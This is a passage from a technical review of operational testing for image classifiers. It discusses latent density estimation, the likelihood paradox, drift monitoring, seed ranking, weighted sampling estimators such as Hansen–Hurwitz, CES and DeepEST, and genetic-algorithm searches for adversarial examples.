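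$$\text{FID}=\lVert m-m'\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(C+C'-2\,(C^{1/2}C'C^{1/2})^{1/2}\right).$$

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A distance of zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

They also clustered the encoded images with a standard algorithm and used the V-measure to check how well the clusters matched the true classes. The V-measure is 1 if each cluster contains exactly one whole class and close to 0 if the clusters are unrelated to class.

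| Data set | Latent dimensions | V-measure | FID, fitted density | FID, uniform points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 0.565 | 0.395 | 13.745 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 0.594 | 0.936 | 90.235 |
| SVHN | 4 | 0.015 | 0.961 | 141.134 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.105 | 0.285 | 12.053 |
| CelebA | 32 | 0.166 | 0.231 | 8.907 |

The SVHN V-measure must be wrong, since it is higher than both of the scores it averages (0.013 and 0.011), but the correct value is near zero either way.

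The distances support the modest claim that the density has learned where the training images lie in latent space. Uniform points are an easy baseline to beat because many of them fall where there are no images. The absolute values are hard to interpret. Elsewhere in the paper, CIFAR-10 images with barely visible perturbations have an FID of about 66 from their originals, more than 200 times the value for the decoded samples. Images rebuilt from eight numbers cannot credibly be that much more faithful, so the two calculations presumably used different settings. The values are therefore safe to compare only within the table.

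More importantly, the density is fitted to the training images, and its samples are compared with those same images. A density that reproduced a balanced training set would get a very good FID even if 90% of real inputs belonged to one class. The FID results are therefore no evidence that the density matches an operational profile.

The low V-measures on SVHN and CIFAR-10 mean that images close together in latent space often belong to different classes. The autoencoder compresses each image to four or eight numbers, and these may mostly encode colour, brightness and background, which affect many pixels, leaving little room for the shape of a digit. Principal component analysis, a simpler method of compression, did worse than the autoencoder on all five data sets.

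This doesn't prove that the density is wrong, because a profile has to describe how often inputs occur, and that doesn't require clusters that match the classes. But a high density on SVHN may indicate little more than a common sort of background. Two house numbers with different digits may get nearly the same density, even if one digit occurs ten times as often as the other in use.

Zhao proposes the more relevant test of whether a profile helps to predict outcomes in later operation. The five data sets cannot be used for this test because they include no data from later operation. A tester with a log could fit the profile to the first three months, predict the failure probability in the fourth, and compare the prediction with the observed failure rate.

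### Why high density is not high probability

A density is a probability per unit of volume, so multiplying it by a volume gives a probability. In the two-dimensional example of Dong and colleagues, each cell has an area of 0.000016, so a cell where the density is 2 has a probability of 0.000032. All the cells are the same size, so ranking them by density also ranks them by probability.

HDA testing treats the probability of the region around an image as proportional to the latent density there. This is right only if the regions have equal volumes in the autoencoder's latent space, and they may not. If the encoder gave the isolated one of the three training images a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 1, the density at z = 4 would rise from 0.13 to 0.53, twice the density between the two neighbours, though it would still be one image out of three. In eight dimensions, halving every standard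 deviation multiplies the peak of an image's Gaussian by 256. An image can therefore have a very high density because the encoder gives it a small standard deviation, even if images like it are rare.

An encoder may also pack a whole class into a small, dense area of the latent space even if that class is no more frequent than others. This could happen to the digit 1 because pictures of it look much alike. To estimate the failure probability on MNIST, Dong and colleagues used densities in an eight-dimensional latent space as weights. Their estimates were much lower than with equal weights, which they took to imply a very uneven profile. The variance oscillated as they sampled more images. On CIFAR-10, with sixteen dimensions, the weights were more even. Nobody operates a system whose inputs are the MNIST training set, so it is unclear how much of the unevenness reflects frequency and how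 much reflects the geometry of the latent space.

The geometry matters because density depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the brightness x of a picture is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so that its density is 1 everywhere. A second engineer records z = x² instead. The same pictures now have a density of 5 at x = 0.1 and about 0.56 at x = 0.9, so the dark ones seem nine times "denser". The probability of a brightness between 0.1 and 0.2 is still 0.1 for both engineers. The general rule, for an invertible change of coordinates f, is

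$$p_{f(X)}(f(x))=p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1},$$

where the determinant measures how much f stretches the volume around x.

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show that, under weak assumptions, an invertible change of coordinates can make any distribution's density uniform or rank its points by density in almost any order. Their argument concerns detecting unusual inputs but applies equally to identifying common ones. Two autoencoders trained on the same images may use different latent coordinates, so different images may have high density in each latent space, even if both densities are perfectly accurate.

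Another difficulty is that, in high dimensions, few draws from a Gaussian fall near its centre, where the density is highest. In a standard Gaussian with 32 dimensions, the number used for CelebA, a typical draw lies at a distance of about √32 ≈ 5.7 from the centre. The density there is e⁻¹⁶, or about a ten-millionth, of the density at the peak. Only about 0.8% of draws fall within a distance of 4. Density also varies greatly among ordinary draws. A draw at a squared distance of 24 has about 3,000 times the density of one at 40, although each is only one standard deviation from the average squared distance of 32. The density in HDA testing is a sum of many Gaussians, so these exact figures don't carry over, but a tester who always takes the densest images may likewise be testing a small and unrepresentative part of use.

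There are two fairly simple ways to avoid the problem. A tester who has a log of images from use can draw from it at random, which follows the profile without any density estimate. Alternatively, the tester can estimate the ratio of the density in use to the density of the training data at the same point. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. The class weight π/τ is a simple ratio of this kind. Both approaches need data from use, though, and fitting a density to the training set is appealing because it doesn't.

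### Foreign images with high likelihoods

A density model can also fail to recognise images that don't belong to the application. Some generative models, which learn to produce new examples resembling their training data, can compute a density for any input, usually called its likelihood. These models may give unfamiliar data higher likelihoods than familiar data. For example, a model trained on images of animals and vehicles might give house numbers a higher likelihood than new images of animals and vehicles. Researchers now call this the likelihood paradox, and *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) credits Nalisnick and colleagues with observing it.

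*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) gives an example with normalizing flows, which turn a simple distribution into a complicated one through invertible steps. Flows trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA gave higher likelihoods to SVHN's images of house numbers than to images from their own datasets, especially when the training images were more complex than the unfamiliar ones. Surprisingly, partly trained models were mostly better than fully trained ones at distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar images.

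Researchers disagree about the cause. *Resultant* (2024) reviews several explanations, including the simplicity of the foreign images, the curvature of flow models and an imperfect match between the model and the true distribution. It points out that simplicity cannot explain cases where both sets of images are similarly complex. Le Lan and Dinh argue that a better model wouldn't be enough, because the coordinate problem remains even when the density is exactly right. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives an example where a search for low-density points misses its target after a change of variables.

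One solution is to test for typicality, which means checking whether an input's log-density is close to the average instead of whether it is high. For the 32-dimensional Gaussian, this sensibly rejects the centre. But Le Lan and Dinh note that in coordinates where the density is flat, every point passes the test. Other methods divide the likelihood by that of a second model or correct it for image complexity. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, perturbs each input before computing its likelihood, with stronger perturbations for inputs that are less similar to a stored set of familiar images, and reports that this restores the expected order on standard benchmarks. The method therefore needs a measure of similarity to the stored images in addition to the likelihood.

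The problem persists in more powerful models. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a Diffusion Transformer, a modern type of image generator, can fail badly at recognising foreign data. In another experiment, making a simple density model less accurate steadily improved its detection of foreign images.

None of these experiments used the density estimate from HDA testing, which works on a few latent features instead of pixels. Its weakness is that an encoder that reduces 3,072 pixel values to four numbers must map many different pictures to the same place, and some of them may be foreign to the application. This matters little when all the seeds are real pictures from the application, but it matters more when testers use density to filter generated images. Features from a large pretrained network would probably separate the classes of CIFAR-10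 better than eight autoencoder dimensions do, but a density over them would still depend on the choice of coordinates.

### When the profile moves

Even a correct profile goes out of date. In *An Empirical Study on Data Distribution-Aware Test Selection for Deep Learning Enhancement*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) attribute this partly to changes in user behaviour, seasonal patterns and harmless alterations of the inputs. Their method uses a detector to divide new data into familiar and unfamiliar inputs, then selects some of each for retraining.

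A detector like this can miss a change in the profile. At the recycling plant described earlier, frosted bottles rise from 0.5% of inputs in summer to 23% in winter. If the training set contained a few frosted bottles, every winter picture may look familiar to the detector, even though the failure probability triples. Testers have to monitor how often each kind of input occurs, as well as individual inputs, to notice such a change. A detector based on likelihood could also miss new inputs that are simpler than the training images, because of the paradox.

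Dong and colleagues suggest continuously updating the density estimate from the stream of inputs and pairing it with a change-point detector, an algorithm that looks for the moment when a stream's statistics shift. If the profile is divided into categories, a simple version only needs to count the inputs in each. Suppose a category makes up 10% of the profile and the testers examine 400 inputs a week. They would expect 40 in the category, with a standard deviation of 6, and might raise an alarm above 58 or below 22, three standard deviations from the expected count. A rise to 20% would almost certainly trigger the alarm within a week, but a rise to 12% would usually go unnoticed, because detecting a two-point difference at three standard deviations takes about 2,000 inputs. With ten categories, they would also expect one or two false alarms a year.

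These figures assume that the inputs are independent. Successive pictures from one camera often show the same scene in the same light, so 400 of them may carry much less information than 400 independent ones. In that case, the limits should be wider.

Zhao's 2026 proposal is a dated operational profile with an estimate of its uncertainty, a list of its gaps and triggers for updating it. He would combine light monitoring with periodic updates, and reserve full test campaigns for material changes. He presents this as a research agenda and has not yet validated it as a whole.

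He leaves open what the triggers should be, but a sensible one is a change large enough to alter a decision. In the recycling example, if crushed bottles stay at 8% of inputs and torn labels at 1.5%, fixing the crushed-bottle failure helps more than fixing the torn-label and frost failures together until frosted bottles exceed 6.5%. A rise in frosted bottles from 0.5% to 2% would change the estimated reliability but not which failure to fix first, whereas a rise to 6% would be a good reason to collect more data. If the classifier's error rate within each category stays the same, the testers can put the new shares into the weighted sum without testing everything again.

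## Choosing which inputs to test

Even with a good estimate of the operational profile, a tester has far more candidate inputs than the budget allows them to test. They can score every candidate and test only those with the highest scores, or draw candidates at random, giving a higher chance to those that seem likely to cause failures. Either method can find more failures than plain random sampling, but only weighted random drawing also lets the tester estimate how often the system would fail in use.

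HDA testing starts from labelled pictures, ranks them and uses the best ones as seeds for later searches, so its budget is the computing effort of those searches. The sampling methods start from a log of unlabelled inputs, and their budget is the number of inputs that someone can label. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to know how well a model trained elsewhere recognises malignant tumours in its own patients' scans. Collecting scans is fairly easy, but labelling one correctly may take a biopsy.

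### Two cheap signs of a vulnerable seed

HDA testing looks for seeds that are probable in use and have low local robustness, meaning that much of the norm ball around them is misclassified. However, a tester can only measure local robustness by running the classifier on many inputs from the ball, which uses up the budget that a good choice of seeds was supposed to save. Huang and colleagues call this a paradox and avoid it by predicting local robustness from two quantities they can compute without searching the ball.

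The first is based on the gradient of a loss. If f_i(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class i, and y is the true label of picture x, the loss and the gradient score are

$$J(f(x),y)=\max_{i\neq y}\bigl(f_i(x)-f_y(x)\bigr),\qquad S_{\text{grad}}=\lVert\nabla_x J(f(x),y)\rVert_\infty.$$

The loss is the classifier's highest output for any wrong class minus its output for the true class, so it is negative when the classifier is right. The gradient score is the fastest rate at which changing any single pixel would change the loss. A high score suggests that failures are close to the input.

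This score considers only the most sensitive pixel, which is odd because a perturbation within the norm ball can change every pixel. In the earlier example with 784 weights of 0.1, the largest gradient is 0.1, yet shifting every pixel by 0.02 changes the lead by about 1.6. A picture whose only sensitive pixel has gradient 0.5 would score five times higher, although the same shift would change its lead by only 0.01. The sum of the absolute gradients would be a more natural predictor.

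The other quantity, the separation score, compares the classifier's output for the seed with its outputs for pictures that have a different label:

$$S_{\text{sep}}=\min_{\hat x:\ \hat y\neq y}\lVert f(x)-f(\hat x)\rVert_\infty.$$

Suppose a picture of a 7 gets a probability of 0.55 for "7" and 0.45 for "1", while some picture of a 1 gets 0.40 and 0.60. The two pictures' probabilities differ by at most 0.15 for any class. If no other picture with a different label is closer, the separation score of the 7 is 0.15. Computing this score requires only the classifier's outputs, whereas the gradient score requires access to the network's internals.

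### Ranking by density and vulnerability

Huang and colleagues put each candidate's latent density and one of its two indicators on the same scale, multiply them, and keep as many of the top candidates as the budget allows. The gradient score can be used as is because it is high for vulnerable seeds, but the separation score is low for them, so the tester must invert it first. The description of the method omits this step, but the experiments must have included it, because the selected seeds were much less robust than random ones.

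Three invented candidates show why the inversion is necessary, and that the way of doing it can change the ranking.

| Candidate | Density | Separation | Density × separation | Density × (1 − separation) | Density ÷ separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.720 | 0.180 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.120 | 0.480 | 3.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 2.0 |

Without the inversion, candidate A ranks first, although it is the hardest of the three to break. Both inversions rank B first because it is fairly common and fairly vulnerable. If two seeds can be chosen, subtracting the separation from 1 adds A, which is common but hard to break, while dividing by the separation adds C, which is rare but easy to break. The product's trade-off between frequency and vulnerability therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

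This problem would not arise if the first factor were the probability that an input falls in the ball and the second were the share of the ball that fails. Their product would then be the ball's contribution to the failure probability. Huang and colleagues modelled their ranking on a reliability measure of this kind, but latent density is only a rough substitute for the first factor, and a separation score has no fixed relation to the second.

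### How well the signs predict failures

To check the indicators, Huang and colleagues chose 1,000 test pictures at random from each of their five image data sets and estimated the failing share of the norm ball around each picture. They correlated the logarithm of this share with the logarithm of each indicator, using ten trained networks per data set. Ignoring sign, the average correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 for the gradient score and from 0.56 to 0.79 for the separation score. The gradient score did better on MNIST and the separation score on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about a third of the variation, and one of 0.79 for about 60%, so the indicators are useful but will be inaccurate for many individual seeds.

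Better seeds also made searches more successful where there was room for improvement. On MNIST, a standard gradient attack found an adversarial example near 42% of random seeds and near 79% of selected ones. On the other four data sets, the attack already succeeded with at least 95% of random seeds. On CIFAR-10, a much weaker search, guided by how many neurons the tests activate, succeeded with 15% of random seeds and 45% of selected ones.

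A search can find a failure near a seed that contributes almost nothing to the failure probability. On MNIST, the average logarithm of the failing share was about −65 for random seeds and −22 for selected ones. If these are natural logarithms, −22 corresponds to a failing share of about two in ten billion, and in base 10 the share would be even smaller. The random disturbances used to measure local robustness would therefore almost never cause such a failure, whereas the networks already misclassified about 1.3% of unaltered test pictures. A few seeds may have much larger failing shares than the average, but for most of the MNIST seeds, a repair would hardly change what users experience.

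On Fashion-MNIST, the average for the selected seeds was −1.2, which corresponds to a failing share of about 29% with natural logarithms and 6% with base 10, so repairing failures around those seeds could matter a great deal. The same ranking can therefore lead testers to important failures in one application and negligible ones in another. A tester would have to measure the failing share around at least a few of the chosen seeds to know which.

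### A comparison that favours density

Huang and colleagues also compared their seeds with random ones and with seeds chosen using two existing scores. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) measures distances between the activations that pictures produce in one layer of the network. It divides a picture's distance to the nearest picture of its predicted class by its distance to the nearest picture of another class, so a high score means that the picture is unusual for its predicted class. DeepGini is one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities, so it is highest when the probability is spread evenly over many classes.

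The average densities of 100 seeds, normalised by the training data, were as follows.

| Data set | Random | DSA | DeepGini | HDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0034 | 0.0016 | 0.0018 | 0.0293 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.0033 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 | 0.0226 |
| SVHN | 0.0032 | 0.0013 | 0.0008 | 0.0132 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0033 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.0397 |
| CelebA | 0.0034 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.0118 |

HDA's seeds have 3 to 12 times the density of random ones. Huang and colleagues call this unsurprising, since HDA selects for density. The comparison confirms that the ranking works as intended, but it doesn't show that the selected seeds represent real use better, because the same density estimate is used both to select the seeds and to evaluate them.

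The low densities of the DSA and DeepGini seeds also matter less if the candidates come from an operational log. Huang and colleagues explain that these scores favour pictures that the network is likely to misclassify, which usually lie outside the main distribution. But every logged picture has actually occurred, so one that the classifier gets wrong is a failure in use, whatever its latent density. A tester who wants to reduce the failure probability should therefore not reject such pictures and choose high-density seeds that the classifier gets right, because those lead to failures only after someone alters them.

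### When the top of the list is all alike

Similar pictures tend to get similar scores, so the top-ranked ones can be many versions of the same thing. In Huang and colleagues' illustrative example, the selected seeds come from the highest peak of the density. They also suggest dividing the local tests among the selected seeds in proportion to density, which concentrates the testing further.

Suppose a log contains 200 pictures of upright bottles with scores around 0.61 and 200 of tilted bottles with scores around 0.58. A tester who keeps the top 100 may get only upright bottles, although the tilted ones are almost as promising. If a few repairs fix the model's errors on upright bottles, most of those 100 tests were redundant. Drawing 100 pictures at random in proportion to their scores would give about 51 upright and 49 tilted bottles.

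A tester with a larger budget should spread the tests more widely, as with the failure regions in Frankl and colleagues' model, but top-k ranking (keeping the k highest-scoring candidates) does not adjust for this. A tester could limit the number of seeds per class or per cluster of similar pictures, but a group wrongly scored as safe would still get few or no tests.

### Weighting each failure by its chance of selection

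Random drawing with unequal probabilities gives every candidate some chance. The share of failures in such a sample is too high, because the tester has deliberately looked for trouble, but a simple weighting corrects it. Let the log contain N inputs, let π be the probability that a given draw selects input i, and let z be 1 if the system fails on that input and 0 otherwise. After n draws, the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator of the failure probability is

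$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{z_i}{N\pi_i}.$$

In this sum, i runs over the drawn inputs. The estimator is unbiased because the selection probabilities cancel. On any one draw, the expected value of the weighted result is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i\,\frac{z_i}{N\pi_i}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i,$$

which is the failure rate of the whole log. This holds even if the scores behind the probabilities are useless, as long as every failing input has some chance of selection. Bad scores make the estimate less precise, but they don't push it systematically up or down.

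Suppose a log has 1,000 images, and the 100 that look suspect receive half of the draws. Each suspect image then has a probability of 0.5/100 = 0.005 per draw, and each ordinary one has 0.5/900, or about 0.00056. In 100 draws, 20 of 50 suspect images and 1 of 50 ordinary images fail. The raw failure rate is 21%. In the weighted sum, a suspect failure counts as 1/(1,000 × 0.005) = 0.2 and an ordinary failure as 1.8, so the corrected rate is

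$$\frac{20\times0.2+1\times1.8}{100}=0.058,$$

or 5.8%. The single ordinary failure supplies almost a third of the estimate. With no ordinary failure the result would have been 4.0%, and with two it would have been 7.6%.

If the true failure rates are 40% for suspect images and 2% for ordinary ones, and the tester fixes the number of draws from each group, how many draws the suspect images should get depends on the tester's aim.

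| Draws from suspect images, out of 100 | Expected failures found | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8 | 2.0 percentage points |
| 28 | 12.6 | 1.7 percentage points |
| 50 | 21.0 | 1.9 percentage points |
| 95 | 38.1 | 5.7 percentage points |

Plain random sampling would also find about 5.8 failures, with a standard error of 2.3 points. A tester who gives the suspect images 28 or even 50 draws therefore finds more failures and gets a smaller standard error. Beyond 50 draws, the tester finds still more failures but learns too little about the ordinary images, which make up 90% of the log.

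If all 100 draws go to the suspect images, the tester can expect 40 failures but cannot estimate the overall failure rate. The ordinary images then have a selection probability of zero, and no weighting can correct for leaving them out. Top-k ranking has the same problem, because it always selects the k highest-ranked candidates and never selects the rest. The basic assumption of *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) is that every unit has a known, nonzero probability of selection.

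### Sampling by confidence and by hidden features

The gain in the table comes from what statisticians call conditioning. If H is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and Z is something the tester can observe about an input before labelling it, the law of total variance says that

$$\operatorname{Var}(H)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(H\mid Z)\bigr]+\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[H\mid Z]\bigr).$$

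The last term is the variance due to differences between groups with different values of Z. Taking a fixed share of the sample from each group removes this term from the sampling error. In the example with suspect and ordinary images, this term is about 24% of the variance. Li and colleagues point out that conventional coverage testing follows a similar logic, since testers who assume that inputs following the same path through a program succeed or fail together will avoid testing the same path repeatedly.

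For a neural network, an obvious choice of Z is confidence, the highest class probability in the output. Li and colleagues divided the log into the 80% of inputs with the highest confidence, the next 10% and the last 10%, and gave these groups 20%, 40% and 40% of the labels. For three MNIST networks run on data like their training data, the variance of the estimate was 0.20 to 0.38 times the variance under simple random sampling.

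The researchers then swapped the labels of two digits during training, for example 8 and 0, so that the networks would be wrong on those digits in use. The variance rose to between 2.9 and 3.8 times that of random sampling. An increase of this size is expected when confidence carries no information about failures. If failures are equally common in all three groups, the variance relative to random sampling is 0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25, mainly because the tester has given only 20% of the labels to 80% of the log. This is a serious weakness, because a mismatch between training and use is one of the main reasons for testing on operational data.

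Li and colleagues therefore preferred to condition on the outputs of the neurons in the last hidden layer, which they expected to be more stable when the conditions of use change. Their method, cross-entropy sampling (CES), divides each neuron's output range into 20 sections and tries to make the sample fill these sections in the same proportions as the log. It starts with 30 random inputs. It then repeatedly draws 300 random groups of five inputs and adds the group that minimises

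$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{z=1}^{20}P_S^{(i)}(z)\,\log P_T^{(i)}(z),$$

where m is the number of neurons, and the two P's are the shares of the log S and of the sample T that fall into section z of neuron i. Treating the neurons separately in this way ignores any dependence between them, but it makes the calculation feasible.

In 20 experiments with handwritten digits, steering angles and photographs of objects, the variance of CES's estimates was 0.375 to 0.708 times that of simple random sampling. The variance of an estimate from a random sample is inversely proportional to the sample's size, so at a ratio of 0.5, CES needs half as many labels for the same precision. CES also did better than random sampling on the networks with swapped labels.

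CES estimates accuracy as the unweighted share of correct outputs in the sample. The argument that this estimate is unbiased assumes that the sample reproduces the distribution of hidden features in the log, which a small sample can do only approximately. In later experiments in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, the CES estimates for the least accurate network began to diverge as the sample grew from 200 to 800 inputs, when they should have settled.

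### Looking for failures while estimating accuracy

CES tries to imitate the log, so its samples contain about as many failures as random ones. With an accurate network that is very few. *Operation is the hardest teacher* introduced DeepEST, which tries to find many failures and estimate the accuracy from the same labels. It draws the first input at random. At each later step k, it selects input i with probability

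$$q_k(i)=r\,\frac{W_i}{\sum_h W_h}+\frac{1-r}{N-n_k},$$

where W_i is the total weight linking input i to the inputs already drawn, the sum runs over all inputs not yet drawn, and n_k is the number drawn so far. The weights depend on how suspicious the inputs look. With r set to 0.8, about four in five draws follow the weights, and the rest are purely random in case the weights are misleading. To estimate the failure probability at each step, DeepEST counts the earlier failures in the sample once each, divides the result of the new test by its selection probability, adds the two and divides the sum by N. The final estimate is the average over all steps.

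The 2021 experiments used four measures of suspicion: low confidence, DSA, likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA), and a combination of confidence and DSA. LSA is the negative logarithm of the estimated density of the neuron activations a picture produces, so it favours rare pictures, roughly the opposite of HDA testing. The combination treats confidence × (1 − normalised DSA) as the probability of a correct output.

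Each method selected 200 tests from 10,000 images, and the researchers repeated this 30 times. In the table, a squared error below 1 means the estimate was more precise than one from simple random sampling.

| Network and data set | Accuracy | Failures found, random | Failures found, confidence | Failures found, combination | Squared error, confidence | Squared error, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
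| CN5, MNIST | 99.1% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 98.7% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| CN12, CIFAR-10 | 80.7% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 70.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The paper's abstract claims that its method finds 5 to 30 times more failures than existing sampling methods, but this range holds only for the MNIST networks. Compared with CES, the gain ranged from about 1.1 to 32 times across all networks and measures of suspicion. It was largest where failures were rare and the network had low confidence when it was wrong.

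In every experiment, selecting inputs by confidence found the most failures but gave a less precise estimate than random sampling. With only 30 repetitions, a squared error of 1.2 could easily be due to chance, but one of 7.2 could not. The combination found fewer failures than confidence alone and was more precise than random sampling on three of the five networks. The same conflict appeared in the example with 100 draws, where taking 95 of them from suspect images found the most failures but gave the worst estimate.

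Random sampling can also mislead when failures are rare. With a small budget, 18 of the 30 random samples for the most accurate network contained no failures, so each gave an estimated accuracy of 100%.

### Simpler ways to draw the sample

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling methods on eleven networks with budgets of 50 to 800 tests. The simplest of its new methods, simple unequal probability sampling (SUPS), draws inputs in proportion to their scores and applies the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator. With 200 tests and low confidence as the score, SUPS found an average of 70 failures on the MNIST networks, compared with 81 for DeepEST and 15 for random sampling. On CIFAR-100 it found 144, against 136 for DeepEST and 78 for random sampling.

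It makes sense that SUPS does about as well as DeepEST here, because once DeepEST's weights are active, both methods mostly draw inputs in proportion to their scores. DeepEST is meant to find clusters of failures, but its weights, as described, depend on the inputs' scores and not on how similar two inputs are. With DSA on MNIST, however, DeepEST found 73 failures and SUPS found 25. A likely reason is that DeepEST's threshold concentrates its weighted draws on the most suspicious inputs, while SUPS spreads its draws over all inputs.

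Drawing images in proportion to a score can give a few failures very large weights. Suppose the score is one minus the confidence and averages 0.1 over a log of 1,000 images. An image that the classifier labels with a confidence of 0.999 has a selection probability of 0.001/100 = 0.00001 and a weight of 100. If it is drawn in a sample of 100 and is a failure, it alone adds 100 percentage points to the estimated failure probability. The estimator is still unbiased, so it is correct on average over many samples, but the tester has only one sample, and the estimate from it can be far off.

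Guerriero and colleagues observed such spikes mainly in a method that first draws a group of similarly scored inputs and then an input from that group. SUPS was more stable. A simple safeguard is to make a fifth of the draws purely random, as DeepEST does, because no failure can then have a weight above 5. But if most of the log looks unsuspicious, only about a fifth of the labels provide information about that part.

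The best method in the comparison depended on the aim. Stratified sampling was the most dependable for precise estimates, and was among the best three methods in 22 of 24 combinations of aim and setting. It divides the log into ten groups by score and takes more inputs from groups that are large or have widely varying scores. SUPS was most often among the best three for finding failures and for a compromise between the two aims. Confidence was the best score for finding failures in 243 of 270 classification settings, while DSA was most often the best score for precise estimates.

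However, most of the differences in precision were not statistically significant, and simple random sampling was often among the best three methods, especially with large samples. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* cites a similar result for language models: no method of selecting test questions consistently beat a random subset when the tested model was more accurate than the models used to develop the method. A tester who only wants to know the failure rate therefore gains little from a complicated method. Sampling with unequal probabilities is easier to justify when the tester also wants to use the labeled inputs to find failures to repair.

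Recent studies treat finding failures and estimating performance as separate aims. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies SUPS, DeepEST and related methods to language models for code, and measures the failures each method finds separately from the error of its estimate. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) examines whether scores known to be good at finding faults, such as DeepGini, can also estimate performance. For estimation, it recommends scores that favour diverse inputs.

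### What a tester can claim afterwards

Suppose an HDA tester searches around the 100 top-ranked seeds and finds an adversarial example for 90 of them. The tester can claim to have found 90 failures near pictures that are typical according to the density model. This 90% is not a failure probability, because the tester did not search around the other seeds, and a deliberate search finds failures that ordinary disturbances might never cause. If the tester repeats the search on a second network and finds adversarial examples for only 60 of its 100 top-ranked seeds, that does not prove the second network is more reliable in use. The ranking depends on the network, so the two searches may have started from different pictures.

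Weighted sampling lets the tester estimate the failure probability with a margin of error, but only for the log the inputs came from. If the recycling plant's log covers only the summer, the estimate is unbiased for the summer failure rate but may be far too low for the winter. How inputs entered the log also matters. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* warns that human graders often see an interaction because a user complained or a reviewer noticed something. The chance of selection is then unknown, so the tester cannot weight the inputs correctly. In the paper's experiment with users' ratings of conversations, the resulting bias persisted as the sample grew.

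A tester can combine the two procedures by drawing seeds from the log with known, unequal probabilities that favour vulnerable and frequent kinds of input. After labelling the seeds, the tester can estimate the failure probability from those the classifier gets wrong, and search for further failures around those it gets right. The tester must leave the altered pictures from the search out of the estimate, because their probability of occurring in use is unknown.

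## Searching for failures near a chosen input

Most of the seeds HDA testing selects are pictures the classifier gets right, so the tester has to alter them to find a failure. Trying every small alteration is impossible, because even if each of the 1,024 pixels in a grey picture could only go up or down by one fixed amount, there would be 2^1,024 versions. The local stage of HDA testing therefore searches for versions the classifier gets wrong but that still look like the seed.

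### Balancing failure against appearance

For a seed x with true label y, Huang and colleagues look for the altered picture x′ that solves

$$\max_{x'}\; J(f(x'),y)+\alpha\,L(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert x-x'\rVert_\infty\le r.$$

J is the loss used to compute the gradient score for seeds, and it is positive when the classifier fails. L is the perceptual quality of x′, meaning how closely it resembles the seed, and α is the weight on L.

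The condition on the right keeps x′ inside a norm ball of radius r, which ranged from 0.03 for SVHN and CIFAR-10 to 0.1 for MNIST. Huang and colleagues chose r so that differently labelled pictures are at least 2r apart. An altered picture inside the ball is therefore never closer to a picture with another label than to its own seed, which makes it likely, but not certain, that it keeps the seed's label.

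Ideally, L would be the local distribution, which gives the probability of each picture in the ball. Since nobody knows this distribution, Huang and colleagues replace it with one of three common measures of image quality, and concede that none of them is the true distribution:

- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared changes in pixel value. If every pixel changes by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the MSE is 0.0004. A lower value means better quality, so the search uses its negative.
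- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same error in decibels, as 20 log₁₀(MAX/√MSE), where MAX is the largest possible pixel value. In the same example it is about 34 decibels, and higher is better.
- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the average brightness, the contrast and the pattern of light and dark in the two pictures, and multiplies the three results. Identical pictures score 1.

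PSNR depends only on MSE, so the two always rank altered pictures in the same order and differ only in how they trade quality against loss. As expected, they performed almost equally well. On CIFAR-10, the FID between the seeds and the altered pictures was 66 with MSE and 67 with PSNR, compared with 76 with SSIM and 96 when the search used the loss alone. Huang and colleagues used MSE in their later experiments.

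### Breeding altered pictures

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. Like the separation score, it needs only the classifier's outputs. The version in HDA testing works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the seed and add random noise between −r and r to every pixel.
2. Calculate each copy's fitness, and draw parents at random with probabilities proportional to fitness.
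3. Cross pairs of parents by swapping half of their pixels, which gives two children.
4. Mutate the children by changing some of their pixels at random, without leaving the norm ball.
5. Put the children and their parents together as the next generation, and return to step 2.

The search ends when the best fitness stops improving or after a fixed number of generations. Huang and colleagues used a population of 1,000 and at most 500 generations, so searching from one seed can require roughly half a million classifications.

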